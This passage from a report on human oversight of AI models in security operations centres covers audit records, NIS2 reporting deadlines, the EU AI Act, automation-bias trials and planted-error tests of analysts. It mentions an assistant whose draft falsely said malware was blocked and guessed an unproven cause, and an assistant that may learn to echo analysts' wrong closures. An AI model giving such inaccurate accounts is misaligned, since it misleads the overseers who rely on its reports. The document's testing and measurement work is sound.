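| Edits | Each change, with the editor, time and reason | Vogt removed the guess about the phishing email |
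| Queries | Every search by the assistant or the analyst, including those that failed or found nothing | The assistant searched only the logs of PC-114 |
| Records | Saved copies of the log lines, with their source and the time of collection | PC-207 recorded the sign-in at 09:33 |
| Decisions | Each action, who approved it, and what nobody had checked at the time | Vogt isolated PC-207 before she had spoken to Martin Keller |

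The unedited draft is the item a SOC is most likely to lose, since many tools save only the latest version of a document. Without it, nobody can later tell the assistant's mistakes from the analyst's. The saved records matter because ordinary logs expire. A SOC can store each copy with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone changes the file, the hash will almost certainly no longer match.

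NIST's guidance supports most of this list. NIST asks organisations to record what staff do during an investigation and to preserve the integrity of those records (nobody has altered them) and their provenance (their origin is clear). Formal chain-of-custody procedures, which document everyone who has handled a piece of evidence, may not be necessary for every incident, but Nelson and colleagues still regard the data from an ordinary incident as evidence.

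Keeping every file forever is risky because the files may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, or employees who did something wrong. Nelson and colleagues therefore recommend limiting access and setting retention periods that reflect both the cost of storage and the possibility of a prosecution. They also recommend a report at the end of recovery that covers the incident, the response and the lessons learned.

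### What the official texts require

NIST's guidance is voluntary for organisations outside the US federal government. It has no detailed procedure like Vogt's, because Nelson and colleagues think the technical details vary too much and change too quickly for a fixed document. But it does recommend that investigators establish the sequence of events and which assets were involved in each, and the assistant's draft failed on both.

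The European Union's NIS2 directive does impose duties on the organisations it covers, which it calls essential and important entities. In that directive, the European Union (2022) set deadlines for reporting a significant incident to the national authority or to the country's official incident-response team. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes such an incident as one that has caused or could cause severe operational disruption, financial loss or damage to people. Suppose that the wholesaler falls under NIS2 and that Vogt's decision at 10:41 UTC is when it becomes aware of a significant incident:

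| Report | Deadline | Latest time in the Keller case | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 10:41 UTC on 4 February | Where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act or an effect across borders |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 10:41 UTC on 6 February | An initial assessment of severity and impact, with any available technical signs of the attack |
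| Final report | One month after the notification | 6 March, if the notification went in on 6 February | Among other things, the measures taken or under way and any cross-border impact |

The first two deadlines are maximums, because the directive also requires both reports "without undue delay". If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead and submits the final report within a month of handling the incident. Providers of trust services, such as electronic signatures, must send the notification within 24 hours if an incident affects those services.

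A partly checked timeline is good enough for an early warning. According to the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, the warning should contain only what is necessary to make the authority aware of the incident. ILR, Luxembourg's regulator, accepts a warning even when the organisation can't yet define the impact and the incident may turn out not to be significant. Vogt's company could therefore report the two computers and list the point of entry as unknown. If it had repeated the assistant's guess about the phishing email, it would have had to correct itself later.

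The original draft could have caused a worse problem, because a company that believed its security software had blocked the malware would probably have sent no warning. It is less clear when an organisation becomes "aware" if its assistant finds evidence of a serious attack hours before anyone reads the write-up. A cautious organisation would count from when the assistant found the evidence and take legal advice.

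Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to systems that the act classifies as high-risk, so it usually won't cover an assistant used solely for cybersecurity. The high-risk category closest to a SOC's work is safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. However, the European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, part of the act's preamble, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists a system that watches an energy grid's communication networks and alerts security staff as an example outside the high-risk category.

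That example is close to a read-only assistant but less close to one that can act, because its system operates independently of the equipment that controls the physical grid. CyberAlly, by contrast, isolated industrial controllers in a simulated railway. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed safety functions to those of systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. However, the amended definition also covers a component whose failure endangers people or property, and an assistant that could wrongly disconnect a train's controller might meet that part. The preamble supports the opposite reading, but it only guides interpretation and does not override the articles. An operator that gives an assistant such powers should not assume that the cybersecurity exclusion covers it.

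The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, and some of the examples are hard to reconcile. One treats software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions as high-risk, while another excludes software that detects them for a human operator to check. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds that a system outside the critical-infrastructure category could still be high-risk as part of a regulated product. An assistant with a second purpose needs a separate assessment. One that also rated employees' behaviour for their managers, for instance, might come under the act's employment category.

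If an assistant is high-risk, both its supplier and its users have duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) mentions human oversight and monitoring among the users' duties under Article 26. These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they will start on 2 December 2027 for the critical-infrastructure and employment categories, instead of 2 August 2026.

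## Measuring whether analysts catch the assistant's errors

A procedure or a law can require an analyst to review every write-up, but her signature doesn't show that she would have noticed a mistake. Most of the figures that SOCs already collect don't show it either. A common one is the override rate, the share of the assistant's verdicts that analysts change. In this invented comparison, analysts at two SOCs each override 20 verdicts in every 1,000, and they are right every time:

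| Per 1,000 verdicts | First SOC | Second SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts from the assistant | 25 | 200 |
| Wrong verdicts that analysts override | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong verdicts that remain | 5 | 180 |

Analysts at two SOCs could each override 2% of their assistant's verdicts, even if one team catches 80% of a good assistant's mistakes and the other catches 10% of a bad assistant's. To tell the two apart, a manager needs to know how many verdicts were wrong. The manager can't get that number from the analysts, because they can't report errors they missed.

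Agreement between analyst and assistant has a similar flaw. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person who reached the same conclusion independently looks just like one who accepted the AI's. Some researchers therefore ask people for their own answer first and count how often they switch to the AI's. Counting acceptance of good advice and rejection of bad advice separately also helps, because someone who accepts everything scores perfectly on the first count. Neither the university's 90% reuse figure nor the preference for edited drafts at Google measures how many errors got through.

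Time saved is also a poor measure of oversight, because analysts can save time by checking less. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that analysts with Microsoft's phishing assistant found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes the assistant makes no mistakes and analysts never open an email it labels harmless. Skipping those emails accounts for 83% of the gain. If a fifth of the emails are malicious and the assistant makes mistakes at a more realistic rate, the gain falls to about three times.

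### A planted-error test with security analysts

The same Microsoft trial provides the most direct evidence on whether analysts catch an assistant's mistakes. Bono recruited 167 outside security analysts and had each classify 25 emails as malicious or harmless. Microsoft employees had reported the emails as possible phishing. A control group of 52 worked without the assistant and saw the emails in random order. A second group of 56 saw the assistant's verdicts and could open its reasons, and their list began with the emails it had called malicious. A third group of 59 saw the emails in the same order as the second group but did not know that an AI had chosen the order.

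The assistant had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors by reversing its verdict on 15 of them and supplying a plausible reason for each. For example, a phishing email imitating Microsoft 365 came with the explanation the assistant had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's list contained one phishing email wrongly marked harmless and one harmless email wrongly marked malicious.

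| Email | Assistant's verdict | Wrong answers without the assistant | Wrong answers with its verdict shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious | Malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 35% | 14% |

When the assistant wrongly cleared a phishing email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email nearly three times as often as those who worked alone. Bono had accurately told them that about 5% of the assistant's "harmless" verdicts were wrong, so a general warning was not enough to prevent these misses.

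The gap between 17% and 46% is too large to attribute to chance, but the verdict may not explain all of it. The wrongly cleared email always came after the ones marked malicious, and analysts may have relaxed by then. The third group could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but Bono doesn't publish that group's results on the planted errors.

Bono also concludes that analysts do not accept the assistant's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. That may be true, but each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, so the trial could easily have missed a real increase of 20 percentage points.

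The verdicts did help with harmless emails, where false alarms fell from 35% to 14%. To see the trade-off, suppose that the assistant calls 1,000 emails harmless and 50 of them are really phishing. At the rates in the trial, a SOC would get these results:

| How analysts review the 1,000 emails | Phishing emails missed (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | 50 | 0 |
| With the verdict shown | 23 | 133 |
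| With the verdict hidden | 8 or 9 | About 330 |

Bono recommends the first option, arguing that analysts mostly agree with the assistant anyway and that reading the emails takes time. The argument about time is reasonable, since analysts who saw the verdicts spent about 1.8 minutes on a harmless email, so reading 1,000 would take 30 hours. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but its totals only add up in minutes.) The argument about agreement is weaker, because the same analysts would still catch 27 of the 50 phishing emails. A SOC that doesn't have time to read all the emails could read a random sample with the verdict hidden.

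Microsoft tested its own product, before general release, on one simple kind of case. Bono also excluded 13 participants who scored below 40%. An incident timeline takes longer to check than an email and can be wrong in more ways. No published experiment seems to have planted errors in full timelines and counted how many of them SOC analysts caught. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes, as future work, a study of alert triage with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners.

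### Automation bias in other fields

Researchers have studied automation bias for much longer in aviation and medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, concludes that the bias's size and persistence vary with the task, the design of the screen and whether people are accountable for the result. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. The report adds that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later.

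Experts also follow bad advice, though perhaps less often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then showed them an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, experts changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. In 29 of those cases they corrected a mistake, and in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, they abandoned a correct answer. The 7% understates how persuasive a wrong estimate is, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right.

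*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that the mixed results are partly due to differences in participants and tasks. Five of the studies that found automation bias used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. People paid by the task have little reason to check carefully. Three studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker bias, and all four studies that found none also used experts on suitable tasks. However, Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar job, and they still showed a large bias even though they could earn up to $85 for fast and accurate work, so expertise is only a partial protection.

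### The West Point experiment

The best-known recent evidence that training might help comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were aged 25 or under, had attended university, and came from the earlier experiment *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

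Participants saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could keep or change their answer. In the easier rounds, the picture showed enough to check the advice.

In those rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) for the public. These totals include trials in which the AI was right, so Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The predicted rate of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0–21.3%).

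Training is a plausible explanation, but the researchers accept that they can't prove it. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience of AI. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but this may not account for every difference in ability or effort.

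According to the paper, both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed.

The experiment's results for trained staff are encouraging, but analysts probably have a harder time catching errors than the cadets did. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst usually starts with a finished draft. The cadets also had everything they needed in one picture, while an analyst may have to search several logs. The experiment did not test whether people notice omissions, such as the missing sign-in in the Keller case.

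The effect of telling people how well a system has been tested may carry over better. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Trained people can evidently take account of a system's reliability, so a SOC should give analysts the assistant's measured error rates. This may not be enough, since Bono's analysts had such figures and still missed many errors.

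### Designing a test for a SOC

A SOC can run a similar test with its own write-ups. It needs three conditions:

| Condition | What the SOC provides | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | The alert and the logs | How accurate analysts are without the assistant |
| Assistant alone | The same alert and logs | How many errors its unreviewed write-ups contain |
| Both together | The write-up to review, with access to the logs | How many errors remain, and how many new ones the reviewers add |

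The first condition is easy to leave out, but without it the SOC can't tell whether the assistant has made its analysts better or worse. In Bono's trial, the 46% miss rate would have been hard to interpret without the 17% rate for people working alone. No analyst should see the same case twice, so half the team can investigate a case while the other half reviews the assistant's write-up, and the halves can swap roles for the next case.

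The best errors to use are the assistant's own. Its earlier test on past cases will have produced some wrong write-ups, and the SOC can use them unchanged. It can plant others to cover dangerous mistakes that are too rare to collect:

| Error | How to plant it | What counts as catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that a record contradicts | Write that security software blocked a program that in fact ran | The reviewer says that it ran |
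| Wrong machine or account | Replace a name with a similar one throughout | The reviewer gives the right name |
| Unsupported cause | Add a plausible cause and cite a real but irrelevant record | The reviewer marks the cause as unproven |
| Omission | Delete the entry for a second computer but leave its records in the logs | The reviewer finds the second computer |

The summary and recommendation have to be consistent with the planted error, or reviewers will notice the contradiction without checking any records. Reviewers should also have to say what is wrong, because a vague feeling that a write-up is unreliable won't lead anyone to the second computer.

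Most of the write-ups in the test should be sound. If half of them contain errors, reviewers will soon become more suspicious than usual, and the test will overstate how many errors they normally catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A SOC should repeat the test when its assistant improves, since the remaining errors may be harder to notice and reviewers may have stopped expecting them.

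The test should include junior and senior analysts. In the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, some practitioners argued that only experts can reliably spot a language model's errors, although others thought it helps junior staff most. A SOC should also record how often each reviewer handles the type of case being tested, because years of experience may be the wrong measure. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails, probably because junior staff sort phishing reports more often.

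Each analyst should do some reviews with the usual amount of time and some with much less. Counting missed errors may not be enough to show the effect of time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure did not abandon correct answers more often, but when they did, their new answers were further from the truth. The SOC should therefore also record what each missed error would have led to, such as an attacker staying connected.

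Analysts will probably behave more naturally if the planted write-ups appear in their normal queue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions such "reliance drills" as a way for organisations to monitor over-reliance. Staff should know that drills take place but not when. Someone has to be ready to stop a planted recommendation before a real computer is disconnected, and has to remove the false write-up from the case file afterwards. If managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers may protect themselves by challenging everything.

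### An invented result

Suppose reviewers receive 200 write-ups, 40 of which contain one planted error each. They catch 26 of the 40 errors (65%) and wrongly challenge 8 of the 160 sound write-ups (5%). With only 40 errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 50% to 78%. The interval for the rate of wrong challenges is about 3% to 10%. If a few analysts did most of the reviews, the true uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest, because one careless person could account for many of the misses.

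Suppose also that tests on past cases show that 20% of the assistant's live write-ups contain an error. In 1,000 write-ups, the reviewers' decisions would be:

| Write-ups | Number | Challenged | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an error | 200 | 130 | 70 |
| Sound | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 | 830 |

About 7% of all write-ups (70 of 1,000) would therefore leave review with an error. At the ends of the interval for the catch rate, the figure would be about 4% or 10%. Among approved write-ups, the error rate would be slightly higher, at about 8% (70 of 830). These figures assume that reviewers correct every error they catch and don't add errors to the sound write-ups they challenge.

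Reviewers may also catch some kinds of error much more often than others, which the overall rate of 65% doesn't show. Suppose there were ten errors of each kind, and reviewers caught nine of the contradicted claims, eight of the wrong names, six of the unsupported causes and three of the omissions. If half the errors in live work are omissions and the rest are evenly divided among the other three kinds, reviewers would catch only 53% of errors, and 9% of write-ups would still contain an error after review. Rates based on ten examples of each kind are very rough, but catching only three of ten omissions is still a good reason for reviewers to practise searching for missing events.

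Comparing groups requires more planted errors. If senior analysts caught 15 of 20 errors and juniors caught 11 of 20, two equally good groups would still show a gap that big about one time in five. The SOC would need about 90 planted errors per group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between catch rates of 75% and 55%. A small SOC will have to combine the results of several rounds.

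Comparing reviewed drafts with reports that analysts write alone could change the decision. If 12% of the reports written from scratch contain an error, the 7% rate for reviewed drafts is an improvement, even though reviewers miss a third of the errors. If only 4% do, the assistant saves time but leads to more mistakes.

### Checking live work

Planted errors can only test for mistakes that someone at the SOC has thought of. To find others, the SOC has to check real cases. The most informative method is to have a second analyst reinvestigate a random sample of closed cases, starting each from the alert and the logs. She should not see the assistant's write-up or the first analyst's decision, since either could influence her. If the two analysts reach different verdicts, a third person can compare the evidence.

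A random sample can be used to estimate an error rate, but it must be large to rule out a low one. Suppose the SOC reinvestigates 300 cases closed as harmless and finds no mistakes. If 1% of all closures were wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no wrong ones about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The result therefore rules out only error rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence, so 100 of every 10,000 closures could still be wrong.

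This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases in the sample. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 cases without a mistake. At 20 minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of work instead of 100. The limit also assumes that the second analyst never misses an attack. In Bono's trial, analysts without the assistant missed 17% of the wrongly cleared phishing emails. If the second analyst misses attacks at that rate, the limit for 300 cases rises to about 1.2%, or 120 wrong closures in 10,000.

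A SOC that can't spend 1,000 hours could use half its available time to check a random sample, which gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, and half to check the closures most likely to be wrong or to cause serious damage. These might include cases where the assistant's searches found nothing, or where the alert concerned an administrator's account. The SOC would need to keep the two sets of results separate, because the error rate in the risky cases is a poor guide to the rate in the rest.

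Reopened cases also give the SOC confirmed errors to study. A later alert, a customer's complaint or a newly discovered breach may show that an earlier closure was wrong, and the SOC can then check whether the assistant retrieved the decisive record and whether the reviewer opened it. The number of reopened cases is only a minimum count of wrong closures, and it will be low at a SOC that doesn't re-examine closed cases. Recent closures have also had less time to be proved wrong, so it is fairer to compare months by the share of each month's closures reopened within, say, 90 days.

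The case software can also log which records an analyst opened before she approved a write-up. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking such checks because people who rely heavily on a model and rarely verify its output may be relying on it too much. Rajhans likewise recommends logging which explanations an analyst looked at before deciding. A log with no opened records is strong evidence that nobody checked them. A log with opened records is weaker evidence of checking, since an analyst can open a record without reading it, especially if she knows her manager counts how many she opens.

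### Comparing verdicts with closing reasons

The easiest live measure compares the assistant's verdict with the reason the analyst selects when closing the case. *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* describes how Elastic, a security software company, does this in its own SOC. At first the two matched about 60% of the time, and analysts stopped reading the AI summaries because they couldn't trust them. Agreement rose to 92% after the company gave the assistant more context, including instructions for each detection rule, personnel data about users, and the closing reasons from the previous 30 days of cases under the same rule.

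This method adds almost no work per case, because every analyst has to choose a closing reason anyway. Analysts can also tick a box marked "AI Incorrect?" and explain the mistake, even when the verdict is right but the summary is wrong. The SOC can then examine the specific cases where the analyst and the assistant disagreed, and detection rules with many disagreements are good candidates for better instructions.

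The 92% that Elastic reports as accuracy is the rate at which the assistant agrees with analysts. If the analyst and the assistant both mistake an attack for harmless activity, the case counts as correct. The assistant's instructions also require it to treat the reasons analysts gave for closing past cases as the truth. If analysts have repeatedly closed one kind of attack as harmless, the assistant may learn to do the same, which would raise the agreement rate. Elastic doesn't publish the number of cases or a separate figure for attacks, so the 92% could hide missed attacks, as assistant A's 99% accuracy did in the earlier example.

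Elastic has since added a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which analysts can press from a phone. It assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closing notes and closes the case. The assistant's instructions call for an opening summary suited to "an analyst who has 5 seconds". The button came after the improvements, so it may not have affected the 92%, but it makes later figures harder to trust because disagreeing takes more work than clicking once to agree. In the annotation experiment, people corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort.

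A SOC can test how much the assistant's verdict influences its analysts by hiding it in a random share of cases until they have chosen a closing reason. Suppose analysts agree with the verdict in 92% of cases when they can see it and 80% when they can't. The difference of 12 percentage points shows that seeing the verdict changes decisions. To learn whether it improves them, someone has to reinvestigate a sample of the cases in which the analyst disagreed with the hidden verdict.

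### Loss of skill

Catching errors takes the same skills as investigating without help, and analysts may lose those skills if the assistant does most of the investigating. A4, an analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues, compared this to people losing the ability to read a map. A4 expected the problem to grow until a SOC could not function without its language models. No study seems to have measured whether SOC analysts get worse at unaided work after using an assistant.

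The closest evidence comes from a medical study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. The report doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points. If it does, the loss could be considerable, since a fall from 30% to 24%, for example, would mean losing one in five findings. The report also cites a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower, but that study can't show whether AI use caused the difference. The report describes research on this question as being at an early stage.

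Some loss of skill may be harmless. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of mental arithmetic, which people can safely lose because calculators are so reliable. Language models are not yet that reliable, and the skills at risk include the judgement needed to notice their mistakes. An analyst who forgets the syntax of a search command can look it up, but one who no longer thinks to ask whether the attacker reached a second computer won't notice when the assistant leaves that computer out.

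New analysts raise a different problem, because they may never learn to investigate alone. Language models can help train them, and a security chief in the interviews said that a system that generates training material had made preparing new staff much faster. A SOC would still have to test those people to find out whether they can work without it.

To check whether analysts' unaided work is getting worse, a SOC could have each analyst investigate two cases a month without the assistant. It could then compare each analyst's accuracy, missed events and time with results from before it introduced the tool. A SOC that already uses an assistant has no such baseline, but it can start now and watch for a decline. The cases should be about equally difficult from one period to the next, and they should include past attacks, because most current alerts are harmless. The blind reinvestigations can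 count towards the two monthly cases.

A small team will detect only a large decline in accuracy. Twelve analysts each doing two cases a month complete 144 in half a year. If they used to get 85% right, comparing two such periods would reliably reveal a fall of about 13 percentage points. Detecting a fall of 6 points would take more than 600 cases in each period. The individual cases may be more useful than the average. If several analysts working alone fail to search for other affected computers, the SOC knows what they need to practise and which of the assistant's omissions they are likely to miss.
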